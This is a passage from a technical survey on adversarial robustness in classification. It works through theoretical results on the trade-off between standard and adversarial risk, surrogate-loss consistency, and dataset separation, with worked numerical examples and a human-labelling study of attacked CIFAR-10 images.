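Stripes of width ε are an artificial case, but Suggala and colleagues showed that a classifier with a low standard risk can also be fragile in one of the simplest models in statistics. Inputs of class y, which is +1 or −1, are Gaussian with mean y·m, where m is a fixed list of d numbers, and each feature has independent noise of variance 1. The Bayes classifier predicts the sign of m·x and has a standard risk of Φ(−‖m‖), where ‖m‖ is the Euclidean length of m. It also serves as the reference classifier, so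 by their definition its adversarial risk is zero. They proved three results, each giving a different reason why a good classifier can be fragile.

Their Theorem 5 concerns a restricted class of models. Every feature has the same small mean, √(2/d), which makes the Bayes classifier's standard risk 7.9%. A classifier that may use only the first half of the features has a standard risk of at least 15.9%. The adversary attacks this classifier the same way it attacked the sum of the first 50 features in the earlier example, without changing the Bayes classifier's answer.

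Suggala and colleagues state that the resulting adversarial risk exceeds 95% once the budget ε reaches some constant divided by √d. That constant is about 3.75 if error is judged against the original label. Under their own definition, the risk is about 82% at this budget and cannot exceed 87% at any budget, because the half-feature classifier and the reference agree on only 87% of inputs before any perturbation. With 10,000 features, the budget is 0.0375, which is larger than the class signal in any one feature (0.014) but very small compared with the noise, which has a standard deviation of 1.

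The restriction on the model matters here. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) prove in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* that, if the classifier can take any shape and the data meet certain conditions, the decision boundary with the lowest adversarial risk lies within a constant times √ε of the Bayes classifier's boundary.

Theorem 6 drops the restriction and applies to a classifier that is almost the Bayes classifier. Only k of the d features carry information about the class. The classifier gives these the correct weights but also gives each of the d − k irrelevant features a tiny weight of ±1/√(d − k). Suppose there are 10,000 irrelevant features, so each has a weight of ±0.01. Suppose also that ‖m‖² is 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83, as in the proof. For an input of class +1, the calculation is as follows.

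1. With the irrelevant features left out, the score has mean 4.83 and standard deviation √4.83, about 2.20. The standard risk is Φ(−2.20), or 1.4%. This is the Bayes classifier.
2. The irrelevant features add noise with mean zero and variance 10,000 × 0.01² = 1. The standard deviation rises to √5.83, about 2.41, and the standard risk to Φ(−2), or 2.3%. The tiny weights have cost 0.9 percentage points.
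3. The adversary moves each irrelevant feature by ε against the sign of its weight. All these moves push the score the same way, so it falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × ε = 100ε.
4. At ε = 0.0966 the score falls by 9.66, which is twice its mean. Every input whose score started between 0 and 9.66 was right before the attack and is wrong after it. That range covers two standard deviations on either side of the mean, or 95.4% of inputs.
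5. The reference classifier ignores the irrelevant features, so its answers do not change. The adversarial risk is therefore at least 95% even by the more lenient definition.

With a million irrelevant features, the Euclidean length of their weights would still be 1 and the standard risk would still be 2.3%. But their absolute values would sum to 1,000 instead of 100, so a budget of 0.00966 would be enough.

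Setting the tiny weights to zero would lower both risks, so this example does not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. But standard risk alone gives little reason to do it, because clean accuracy would rise by only 0.9 percentage points. The adversarial risk, as Suggala and colleagues define it, would fall from over 95% to zero. A classifier trained on limited data will usually have some such weights, because irrelevant features correlate with the labels by chance in any finite sample.

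In Theorem 7 even that small incentive disappears, because the d − k extra features are zero for every input, like pixels at the edge of an image that are always black. Their weights have no effect on the score of any real input, so every classifier with the right weights on the first k features is a Bayes classifier, whatever its other weights are. Gradient descent leaves the extra weights at their random starting values, because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the value of its feature.

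If those starting values are about 1/√(d − k) in size, their absolute values sum to roughly √(d − k), as in Theorem 6. The adversary can change the extra features even though they never vary in the data. Suggala and colleagues conclude that, with high probability, training produces a classifier whose adversarial risk is at least 95% for a budget proportional to 1/√(d − k). They give its standard risk as zero. Since the two Gaussian classes overlap, this can only mean zero excess risk over the Bayes classifier, whose own risk is Φ(−‖m‖).

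More data would not help, because the argument already assumes an unlimited amount. In this linear model, starting the extra weights at zero or penalizing large weights would solve the problem. The theorem does not cover deep networks, so it does not show whether such simple fixes would work for them.

In practice, though, the two risks are related. When Suggala and colleagues used standard training on networks of increasing size on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the adversarial risk fell as the networks grew. They used small perturbation budgets, so the trend doesn't show that size alone would give much protection at the larger budgets customarily used.

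### Perturbations on and off the data manifold

Explanations of adversarial examples often distinguish between on-manifold and off-manifold perturbations. Suppose the data lies on a manifold, a smooth surface with fewer dimensions than the space around it. An on-manifold perturbation moves an input to another point on the surface, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it away from the surface. Theorem 7 is the simplest case of this distinction, where the manifold is the flat k-dimensional subspace in which all the extra features are zero.

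The two can differ enormously for one and the same classifier. Take ‖m‖² = 4.83 again, spread equally over 10 informative features, with 10,000 extra features that are always zero and have weights of ±0.01. At an ℓ∞ budget of 0.0966, the formula for linear classifiers gives these error rates:

| Features the adversary may change | Error rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.4% |
| The 10 that vary in the data (on-manifold) | 2.9% |
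| The 10,000 that are always zero (off-manifold) | 98.6% |
| All of them | 99.4% |

Ordinary training data contains information only about on-manifold perturbations. Such a perturbation leads to an input that the data distribution could have produced, so a mistake on that input also counts toward standard risk, and more data can help correct it. Inputs off the manifold have probability zero, so a classifier can behave in any way there without affecting its standard risk.

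The definition of the correct answer also matters more off the manifold. The data distribution assigns no label to an input that never occurs, so the correct answer has to come from the original input's label or from a reference classifier that labels every input. Nobody can write down the manifold on which photographs are supposed to lie, so researchers who want to measure the two risks separately have to approximate it with a generative model, and their results depend on how good that model is.

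### Small error regions close to almost every input

On-manifold perturbations can be just as damaging when the data is spread evenly over its space. Using the error-region definition, Diochnos and colleagues proved this for uniformly distributed strings of n bits, where an altered string is always as likely as the original.

Suppose the error region contains 1% of all strings. An adversary who may change up to r bits can cause an error on any string within r bits of that region, so the adversarial risk is the share of strings within that distance. This share depends on the region's shape, so a lower bound for all classifiers has to be based on the shape that gives the smallest share.

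That shape follows from an isoperimetric inequality. The familiar one in the plane is that a circle has the shortest boundary of all figures with a given area. Harper (1966) and Nigmatullin (1967) proved the counterpart for bit strings, where the slowest-growing sets are Hamming balls. A Hamming ball consists of all strings within some number of bits of a central string. A ball centred on the string of all 0s contains every string with at most that number of 1s.

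It remains to count 1s. In a random string of 10,000 bits the number of 1s has mean 5,000 and standard deviation 50. The lowest 1% of strings have at most about 4,884 of them, which is 2.33 standard deviations below the mean. Allowing r changed bits extends the ball to strings with up to 4,884 + r. Half of all strings have no more than 5,000, so r ≈ 116 is enough to bring the risk to 50%. In general the standard deviation is √n/2, and Diochnos and colleagues state the results as multiples of √n:

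| Increase in error | Bits needed, large n | Bits needed, any n | For 10,000 bits, by the large-n bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1% to 50% | 1.17√n | 1.52√n | 117 |
| From 1% to 99% | 2.34√n | 3.04√n | 234 |

These are upper limits on what the adversary needs, since any other region expands at least as fast as a Hamming ball. The FIND-S classifier described earlier errs on about one string in a million. Under the bound for any n, the adversary needs to change at most 26 of the 100 bits to reach a risk of 50%. The actual average was about 10.

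Making the classifier more accurate raises the limit only slowly. If the initial error falls by a factor of 10,000, from one in a hundred to one in a million, the number of bits needed to reach 50% only doubles, to about 238 out of 10,000 by the large-n formula. Longer strings favour the adversary because √n grows more slowly than n, so the limit is a smaller fraction of the string. In a string of a million bits, 1.17√n is 1,170 bits, or 0.12% of the total.

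The bound does not apply to a classifier with no errors, because such a classifier has no error region to expand. The bound also shows only that a suitable perturbation exists. Diochnos and colleagues leave open whether an adversary could find it with a reasonable amount of computation.

The bigger reservation is that the argument relies on the uniform distribution. Under it, nearly all strings have a number of 1s within a few multiples of √n of n/2, which is a narrow band compared with n. There is no reason to expect photographs to be concentrated in this way. Suppose 1% of a dataset forms a cluster far from everything else, and a classifier gets only this cluster wrong. Until ε exceeds the gap, expanding the error region by ε takes in no other data, so the adversarial risk remains at 1%.

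Diochnos and colleagues say that their bounds, like similar ones for spheres and Gaussian data, do not cover images or sounds. They mention that the bounds might carry over if a smooth function could turn random bits or Gaussian noise into realistic images, because a small change in the noise would then mean a small change in the image. The more the function magnified small changes, the weaker the resulting bound would be.

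### Minimising the adversarial loss without minimising the errors

A low standard risk does not ensure a low adversarial risk, so the natural approach is to minimise the adversarial risk itself. Adversarial training uses a surrogate for that risk, minimising the worst loss within the perturbation budget. Using a surrogate is less safe here than in ordinary training.

Suppose a classifier has two classes, +1 and −1, and predicts the sign of a score f(x). Its loss on an input x with true class y is φ(y·f(x)), where φ decreases as the score moves further to the correct side. For logistic loss, the two-class form of cross-entropy, φ(α) = log(1 + e^(−α)). A loss is consistent if driving its average toward the lowest possible value always drives the error rate toward its lowest possible value. For standard risk, every convex loss with a negative slope at zero is consistent.

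Meunier and colleagues proved in 2022 that no convex loss is adversarially consistent for all distributions, as Frank and Niles-Weed (2023) recount in *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification*. In the counterexample, both classes are uniformly distributed over the same ball, and the budget equals the ball's diameter, so the adversary can move any input to any other.

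- A score of 0 everywhere counts as a prediction of −1 for every input. Its adversarial risk is 50%, the lowest possible, and its logistic loss is log 2, about 0.693, which is also the lowest possible.
- Now let the score be +0.01 at the centre of the ball and −0.01 everywhere else. The adversary moves inputs of class −1 to the centre and inputs of class +1 away from it, so the adversarial risk is 100%. The worst-case loss is log(1 + e^0.01), about 0.698, for every input.

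Replacing 0.01 with smaller and smaller numbers brings the loss arbitrarily close to its minimum, but the adversarial risk stays at 100%.

Frank and Niles-Weed found the exact condition that rules this out. A loss φ is adversarially consistent if and only if ½φ(α) + ½φ(−α) is smaller than φ(0) for some α. Convex losses can't satisfy this condition, because the average of a convex function at α and −α is never below its value at zero. For an input that is equally likely to belong to either class, a convex loss is therefore lowest on average at a score of zero, where a tiny change in the score can change the prediction. A loss that meets the condition is lowest at scores away from zero, either positive or negative.

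One such loss is the ρ-margin loss, which is 1 for negative α and falls in a straight line to 0 at α = ρ. At α = ρ, the average of φ(α) and φ(−α) is ½, while φ(0) is 1. The disadvantage is that the loss is flat for negative α, so an example firmly on the wrong side contributes nothing to the gradient.

The counterexample is consistent with an upper bound by Zhang and colleagues, which holds for logistic and other convex losses. The bound limits the gap between a classifier's adversarial risk and the Bayes classifier's standard risk to the sum of two terms. One depends on how far the ordinary surrogate loss is from its minimum, and the other is a penalty for scores that change sign within ε. In the counterexample, every input is within ε of one whose score has the opposite sign, so the penalty is at least 1. The bound then holds trivially, because no risk exceeds 1.

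Real training problems rarely have two identical classes, and *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives the conditions under which convex losses do work. If the data has a probability density, the usual convex losses are consistent exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique, apart from differences that do not affect the risk. Equivalently, under some optimal attack, the set of inputs for which the two classes are equally likely has probability zero.

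For two one-dimensional Gaussians of equal variance, this holds as long as ε is less than half the distance between their means. When ε reaches half that distance, the adversary can make the classes coincide, and consistency is lost. In the 100-feature example, this happens at ε = 0.3, so minimising an adversarial cross-entropy at that ε does not guarantee a minimal adversarial risk.

The adversarial loss also bounds the adversarial risk, whatever the distribution. As in ordinary training, every error has a logistic loss of at least log 2, so the adversarial risk is at most the adversarial loss divided by log 2. An adversarial loss of 0.05 means an adversarial risk of no more than 7.2%, provided that 0.05 is the true worst case and not just the highest loss that PGD could find. So the inconsistency is harmless when training can bring the adversarial loss close to zero. Training cannot do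 this on CIFAR-10, where even the most robust model in Bunzel's survey fails on about a quarter of the images under attack.

The results above allow the classifier to be any function, whereas *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) compares each model only with others in a fixed family, such as the networks with a given architecture. Under mild assumptions that most families used in practice satisfy, it proves that no useful bound on the excess adversarial risk exists for the worst-case versions of convex losses and of the sigmoid loss. This extends negative results on convex losses that Awasthi and colleagues published in 2021. The paper also proves useful bounds for the ρ-margin loss, both for linear classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer.

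A related problem arises when someone uses the loss to choose between two models. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) show in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that, at any positive budget, cross-entropy can rank a classifier with an adversarial risk close to 100% above one with an adversarial risk of zero. Suppose there are two classes, and one model gives the correct label a probability of 0.501 on every input under the worst perturbation. It never errs, and its adversarial loss is 0.691. Another model, also under the worst perturbation, gives the correct label a probability of 0.499 on 99% of inputs and nearly 1 on the rest. It errs 99% of the time, but its average loss is lower, at 0.688. Le and colleagues prove that the only losses that always rank models correctly are the error count and rescaled versions of it, with at most a constant added for each label.

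These numbers are contrived, but Le and colleagues also found the effect in trained CIFAR-10 networks. Under their attacks, some networks had a lower error rate but a higher cross-entropy than others they were compared with.

With more than two classes, the mismatch also affects the attack. Le and colleagues cite a proof by Robey and others that the perturbation with the highest cross-entropy may leave the prediction correct even when another perturbation would change it. For example, one perturbation might reduce the correct label's probability to 0.30 and spread the rest thinly over nine other classes. The prediction is still correct, and the loss is 1.20. Another might leave the correct label at 0.45 but raise one wrong label to 0.50, which makes the prediction wrong with a loss of 0.80. An attack that maximizes the loss will select the first perturbation, which is harmless.

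## Must a robust classifier be less accurate, even with unlimited data?

With unlimited data and computing power, a classifier can be as good as the data distribution allows. If robustness still reduces accuracy, the cause must be the distribution, the perturbation budget or the definition of adversarial risk. Such a trade-off is inherent, meaning that no single classifier has both the lowest possible standard risk and the lowest possible adversarial risk. Some distributions provably have this trade-off and others provably do not, but researchers disagree about which kind image data resembles.

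### One reliable feature and many weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues constructed the best-known distribution with an inherent trade-off. With the earlier numbers, it has the same 100 weak features, each with mean 0.3y, and one stronger feature, x₁, which equals the label y in 95% of cases and −y in the other 5%. The adversary has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6, which is twice the magnitude of a weak feature's mean but too small to change the sign of x₁, since x₁ is always +1 or −1 in the data.

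A classifier that adds up the weak features is right on 99.87% of ordinary inputs, far more often than x₁, but it is almost always wrong under attack. The following argument shows that no classifier can do well in both situations.

1. On ordinary inputs, x₁ indicates the wrong class in 5% of cases, while the weak features come from the right one. Let u be the probability that the classifier follows x₁ in such a conflict. In the other 95% of cases, x₁ and the weak features both indicate the right class. Let v be the probability that the classifier contradicts them both. Its standard risk is 0.05u + 0.95v.
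2. The adversary moves every weak feature by 0.6 against y, which gives them exactly the distribution of the opposite class, as in the earlier example.
3. After the attack, x₁ and the weak features conflict in 95% of cases, and the classifier is right only if it follows x₁. In the other 5%, both indicate the wrong class, and it is right only if it contradicts them both. Its accuracy under this attack is 0.95u + 0.05v.
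4. For a given standard risk δ, this accuracy is highest when v = 0 and u = δ/0.05 = 20δ. It then equals 19δ.

A classifier with 99% standard accuracy therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This is because an attacked input looks exactly like an ordinary input of the other class for which x₁ is wrong, so a classifier that gets the rare ordinary case right must get the common attacked case wrong.

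In general, if x₁ is right with probability p, a classifier with standard risk δ has a robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p). The bound is tight at δ = 1 − p, because a classifier that uses only x₁ has accuracy p (95% in this example) with or without the attack. Above 95%, each percentage point of standard accuracy lowers the bound on robust accuracy by 19 points. The Bayes classifier, which has the highest standard accuracy, has a standard risk of 0.05% with the numbers above and an accuracy of about 0.6% under the attack.

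The budget can be very small compared with x₁. With 10,000 weak features, a mean of 0.03 gives the same standard accuracy, and a budget of 0.06 is enough for the attack. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, when the weak features are slightly stronger than in this example, minimising an ordinary margin loss over linear classifiers gives a classifier with more than 99% standard accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy. Minimising the adversarial version of the same loss gives the classifier that relies on x₁.

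### Inputs that an adversary can make indistinguishable

The striped example of Zhang and colleagues has an even simpler trade-off. With stripes of width ε, the Bayes classifier has a standard risk of 0% but an adversarial risk of 100%. A classifier that always predicts +1 has a standard risk of 50%, and its adversarial risk is the same because no perturbation changes its prediction.

No classifier can have a lower adversarial risk than that. Each point x in a stripe labelled −1 can be paired with the point x + ε in the next stripe, which is labelled +1. If a classifier is right about both points, the adversary can make it wrong about both by moving each to the other's position. If it is wrong about at least one, it makes at least one ordinary error and at least one error under attack. Either way, the two kinds of error add up to at least two per pair, so the standard risk and the adversarial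 risk of any classifier add up to at least 100%. Each percentage point taken off one therefore raises the lowest possible value of the other by a point.

The pairing idea applies to any two classes. If two inputs with different labels are within 2ε of each other, an adversary can move both to the same point between them, and whatever the classifier answers there is wrong for one of them. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, turned this into an exact formula for two equally likely classes. Pair off as many inputs of one class as possible with inputs of the other that are within 2ε. If this uses up a share m of each class, then

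lowest possible adversarial risk = m/2,

and some classifier achieves it. The name comes from optimal transport, the theory of the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another. Here, moving probability mass costs nothing up to a distance of 2ε and 1 per unit of mass beyond it, so the cheapest plan costs 1 − m. In the striped example m is 1, which gives the 50% found above. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds of this kind, including explicit ones that use the geometry of high-dimensional data.

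There is a trade-off only if every classifier that reaches the minimum adversarial risk has a higher standard risk than the Bayes classifier. The minimum can be high even when there is no trade-off: in the original 100-feature example, without x₁, it is 50% at ε = 0.3, and the Bayes classifier reaches it.

### Pareto curves for Gaussian data

A Pareto curve shows how much one risk, standard or adversarial, must increase to reduce the other. Each classifier is a point whose coordinates are its two risks, and the curve consists of the points where neither risk can be reduced without increasing the other. If there is no trade-off, the curve is a single point.

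Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020), in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*, calculated the curve for a regression problem, in which the model predicts a number instead of a class. The true value is θ₀·x plus noise, where the features are independent standard Gaussians. The model predicts θ·x, and its loss is the squared error. An adversary with an ℓ2 budget of ε can always increase the absolute error by ε‖θ‖, so a shorter θ is less sensitive to attack. Every point on the Pareto curve has θ = sθ₀ for some s between 0 and 1. In one of their settings, with the noise variance and the squared length of θ₀ both scaled to 1 and ε = 0.5, their formulas give:

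| s | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.05 |
| 0.8 | 1.04 | 1.85 |
| 0.52 | 1.23 | 1.76 |

Starting from the standard optimum, shrinking θ by a fifth raises the standard risk by only 4% and cuts the adversarial risk by about 10%. Beyond that, most of the increase in standard risk brings only a little more robustness. Javanmard and colleagues proved that adversarial training reaches the trade-off curve as the number of training examples per parameter grows, but no amount of data can take a model past it.

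In classification, shrinking all the weights has no effect, because only the sign of the score matters. Whether there is a trade-off then depends on how balanced the classes are and on the adversary's norm. Dobriban and colleagues found the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk for two Gaussian classes with means μ and −μ, unit variance and an ℓ2 adversary. It is the Bayes classifier for the same problem with each mean moved towards the other by ε. If the classes are equally common, the boundary is halfway between the means in both problems, so the same classifier minimises both risks.

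With unequal classes the boundary moves. The attack makes the features less informative, so the optimal robust classifier relies more on which class is more common. Dobriban and colleagues illustrate this with ‖μ‖ = 1, ε = 0.5 and only 20% of inputs in class +1. Their formulas give these risks:

| Classifier | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 11.2% | 20.8% |
| Optimal robust classifier | 13.7% | 18.6% |
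| Always answers −1 | 20% | 20% |

Under attack, the Bayes classifier does slightly worse than a classifier that ignores its input. Dobriban and colleagues also proved that, for any classifier, some linear classifier is at least as good on both standard and adversarial risk. Moving a single threshold therefore traces the whole Pareto curve, and a deep network could not improve on it. In their three-class example, the means are −μ, 0 and μ, and the middle class makes up 30% of the data. A classifier that never predicts the middle class has a lower adversarial risk there than the Bayes classifier.

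The norm matters even when the classes are balanced. For an ℓ∞ adversary and independent features of unit variance, Bhagoji and colleagues showed that the optimal robust classifier subtracts ε from the size of each feature's mean, replaces negative results with zero, and uses what is left as weights. It ignores every feature whose mean is smaller than ε, because the adversary can erase the difference between the classes in that feature.

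For example, suppose one feature has mean 2y, a hundred others have mean 0.3y, and ε is 0.3. The Bayes classifier uses all of them and has a standard risk of 0.02% and an adversarial risk of 17%. The optimal robust classifier uses only the strong feature and has a standard risk of 2.3% and an adversarial risk of 4.5%. This is a smoother version of the trade-off that Tsipras and colleagues found. The trade-off depends on the features having unequal strengths. If they all had mean 0.3y, subtracting ε from every mean would leave their relative weights unchanged, so there would be no trade-off at any ε below 0.3.

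Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, found a similar pattern for an adversary who shifts the whole distribution and is limited only in how far inputs move on average. Their Pareto curves show a trade-off in regression, but for linear classifiers on Gaussian classes, the trade-off disappears if the adversary's distance is measured in ℓ2.

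### The margin condition

All these trade-offs arise where a Bayes classifier's prediction changes close to the data. Suggala and colleagues studied the case where it does not. Their margin condition requires that there be a Bayes classifier whose prediction is, with probability 1, constant within ε of an input.

They consider the objective

standard risk + λ × extra risk from perturbations,

minimised over all possible classifiers, where λ sets the importance of robustness. Their Theorem 3 measures the extra risk against the original labels, so it is the boundary error from the previous section, and λ = 1 gives the usual adversarial risk. Under the margin condition, every minimiser is a Bayes classifier, whatever the value of λ. The proof is short. The Bayes classifier that satisfies the condition has a boundary error of zero because its answer never changes within the budget. It also has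 the lowest possible standard risk. Any classifier that is not Bayes has a higher standard risk and cannot have a negative boundary error, so its total is higher.

Theorem 2 gives the same result when the reference classifier's predictions replace the labels, provided the reference is a Bayes classifier with a margin. Both theorems also hold for the logistic loss if the probability of class +1 stays at least a fixed distance from one half.

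Suggala and colleagues tested the result on points spread evenly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). The label is +1 for 70% of points in the right-hand square and 30% of points in the left-hand square. The best rule predicts the sign of the first coordinate and has a standard risk of 0.3. The nearest edges of the squares are at −1 and +1, so no ℓ∞ perturbation of size 1 or less can take an input across the boundary. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100,000 samples, and the standard risk stayed at 0.3 for every budget up to 1. With larger budgets, it could rise only when λ was also large.

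The example shows that label noise alone does not cause a trade-off. Three labels in ten are unpredictable, but this does not help the adversary, because the noise is the same at every point the adversary can reach.

By Theorem 4, if no Bayes classifier satisfies the margin condition, the minimisers are not Bayes classifiers once λ is large enough. Suppose that, for every Bayes classifier, at least a share q of inputs violates the condition. A Bayes classifier is right about each of these inputs with probability at least one half, and the adversary can then change its answer, so its boundary error is at least q/2. A constant classifier has no boundary error and a total of at most 1, so it beats every Bayes classifier when λ is greater than 2/q.

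This result is weaker than it may seem, because it does not establish a trade-off at λ = 1, the case of ordinary adversarial risk. Since q cannot exceed 1, the proof's threshold for λ is never below 2. When λ is large enough, the objective mostly rewards a classifier for never changing its answer, which a constant classifier achieves perfectly. Two balanced Gaussian classes violate the margin condition at every positive budget, but with an ℓ2 adversary a single classifier still minimises both the standard and the adversarial risk.

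The margin condition is enough to rule out a trade-off, but a distribution can violate it and still have none, as the two squares also illustrate. At ε = 1.2, a tenth of the inputs in each square are close enough to the boundary to be pushed across it, so the Bayes classifier has a boundary error of 7% and an adversarial risk of 37%. By the pairing formula, 37% is the lowest adversarial risk possible at this budget. The constant classifier has a risk of 50%, so it is better only if λ exceeds about 2.9. For λ = 1, the trade-off begins only when ε exceeds about 1.57.

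### Does changing the definition remove the trade-off?

Theorem 1 of Suggala and colleagues holds without a margin condition. It uses their own definition of adversarial risk, which counts a perturbation only if it leaves the reference classifier's output unchanged. If the reference is a Bayes classifier, every minimiser of the combined objective is also a Bayes classifier, for any λ. A classifier that always gives the same output as the reference has zero adversarial risk, because its output changes only when the reference's does. Its standard risk is also minimal, so no classifier can have a lower risk of either kind.

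Under this definition, the trade-off in the model of Tsipras and colleagues disappears. When the adversary shifts all the weak features by 0.6, the Bayes classifier almost always changes its prediction. Since the Bayes classifier is also the reference, the shifted input then counts as a member of the other class. The classifier with 0.6% robust accuracy therefore has an adversarial risk of zero, although the classifier and the attack are the same as before.

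This result is reasonable if the Bayes classifier's answer on the altered input is correct. Suggala and colleagues argue that it usually is, since people label the data for many tasks and robustness is also judged against people. If the labels are what people see in each image, no model can be more accurate than people. In the model of Tsipras and colleagues, x₁ then matches the label with probability p = 1, and their bound of δp/(1 − p) places no limit on robust accuracy.

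But the best reference may be less accurate than the Bayes classifier. Tsipras and colleagues point out that models outperform people on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use brittle features that people ignore. The same could happen if, for example, medical scans were labeled using biopsies and contained faint patterns that doctors cannot see.

Suppose the reference in their model is a person who looks only at x₁. The person's answer stays the same when the adversary shifts the weak features, so the errors this attack causes count towards adversarial risk again. By the definition of Suggala and colleagues, a classifier that adds up the weak features now has an adversarial risk of about 95% and a standard risk of 0.13%. A classifier that copies the person has an adversarial risk of zero but a standard risk of 5%. The combined objective is lower for the second classifier whenever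 λ is above about 0.05.

Suggala and colleagues acknowledge that when the reference is not a Bayes classifier, the standard risk draws the minimiser towards the Bayes classifier, the adversarial risk draws it towards the reference, and λ sets the balance. So although Theorem 1 correctly removes the penalty for following a real change of class, it does not show that accuracy and robustness are compatible when the most accurate classifier relies on features that the reference ignores.

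### Are the classes in image datasets far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that image datasets have no inherent trade-off, because their classes are well separated. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart. Such a distribution always has a classifier that makes no errors on either ordinary inputs or inputs perturbed by less than r.

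The classifier picks the class closest to the input, where the distance to a class is the distance to the nearest point that class could produce. An input x of class y is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from every other. By the triangle inequality, moving x by less than r changes each distance by less than r. The distance to class y then stays below r and the distance to every other class stays above r, so the classifier's output is still y. The distances also change gradually as x moves, so the classifier's scores are smooth functions.

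Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest training image of a different class. They used four datasets, including SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (some of the ImageNet classes, grouped into broader ones). The table gives the smallest distances, for pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Between training images | Between test and training images | Budget ε |
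|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

The measurements exclude a handful of images, mostly duplicates with conflicting labels and very noisy pictures, including three of the 73,257 images in SVHN. Every distance between classes is more than twice the perturbation budget, as the theorem requires. In CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart, so the classifier in the proof would tolerate perturbations of up to 0.106 on the training images, more than three times the usual budget.

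Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off seen in practice is not intrinsic to image classification. They object that the distribution used by Tsipras and colleagues is not r-separated, since its Gaussian classes overlap, and that the attack needs a budget of at least twice the weak features' mean. They also built neural networks that were both accurate and robust on some of the datasets, which shows that such networks exist but not that ordinary training would find them.

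However, the theorem concerns everything that a class could produce, and the measurements cover only samples. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not imply perfect accuracy and robustness on the distribution. They expect nearly identical images from different classes to be too rare to appear in the test sets, and their inference that a robust and accurate classifier exists for the distribution assumes that the samples represent it well.

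That assumption can fail badly when there are many features. Suppose we draw 25,000 inputs from each class of the original 100-feature example, where the floor at ε = 0.3 is 50%. In total, that is as many inputs as in the CIFAR-10 training set. Two inputs from opposite classes are within 1.2 of each other in the ℓ∞ norm only if all 100 features differ by less than 1.2. Each feature does so with probability 0.56, so all of them do with probability 0.56¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻²⁵. Even among 625 million pairs, it is practically certain that none is that close.

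The sample would therefore pass the test for r = 0.6, twice the budget at which robust classification is impossible. Random points in a space with many dimensions are nearly always far apart, even if they come from overlapping distributions. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 colour values each, so their separation is only weak evidence that their distribution has no trade-off.

The optimal-transport floors have the same limitation when calculated from samples. Bhagoji and colleagues took 2,000 training images from each of two classes in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, then matched as many images as possible into pairs within 2ε under the ℓ2 norm. Robustly trained networks had higher losses than the resulting floors, and the gap grew with the budget. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training failed to converge for budgets above 1.5, although the floor didn't reach the loss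 of random guessing until a much larger budget. Yang and colleagues cite this work as showing a floor of zero at typical budgets, which agrees with their own distances.

A floor of zero proves that some function can robustly separate those particular images, but the distribution could still have a positive floor. For the Gaussian sample just described, the same calculation at ε = 0.3 would also give a floor of zero, although the true floor is 50%.

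### Images whose label the attack changed

People can classify many attacked photographs correctly, which is a more direct sign that accurate and robust classifiers exist. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how often people can do this. They trained a CIFAR-10 network with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a record at the time. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including those it got wrong without an attack. Three team members and GPT-4 then labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence as high or low.

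The three people correctly labelled 64% of the attacked images on average, and GPT-4 correctly labelled 44%. Each person did much better on the unaltered versions, so blurry originals don't fully explain the errors. If people would correctly label the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set is 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated the robust accuracy of trained networks to unlimited computing power and found that it too levelled off near 90%.

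An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave it the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of them, the network and most of the labellers chose the same wrong class, because the attack had produced a recognisable object of that class. The other invalid images no longer showed any clear object.

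Three raters from the research team are a small and unrepresentative group, and the estimate assumes perfect human performance on nearly three quarters of the images. On the other hand, AutoAttack was designed to fool the network, and an attack designed to fool people might have changed more labels. The study still gives a rough estimate of how often truth proximity fails, which earlier work had shown only in isolated examples. At 8/255, it fails for a noticeable share of CIFAR-10 images.

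These results are compatible with the large distances that Yang and colleagues measured, because the distance between samples does not show where between them a person would start to see a different class. An attack can make a photograph of a horse look like a deer without bringing it close to any deer photograph in the dataset. Likewise, MNIST training digits from different classes are at least 0.737 apart, but Tramèr and colleagues changed what people read in 21% of their test digits with perturbations of 0.3.

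The classifier in the proof of Yang and colleagues would label the altered horse a horse, because that is the nearest class. It would make no label-based errors, but its answer would differ from people's. A classifier that matched human judgement would have perfect clean accuracy if the labels were clean, but its label-based robust accuracy at 8/255 would be limited to roughly 90%. For such images, minimizing the label-based risk would conflict with matching human judgement, even if the standard risk and the label-based adversarial risk could both be zero.

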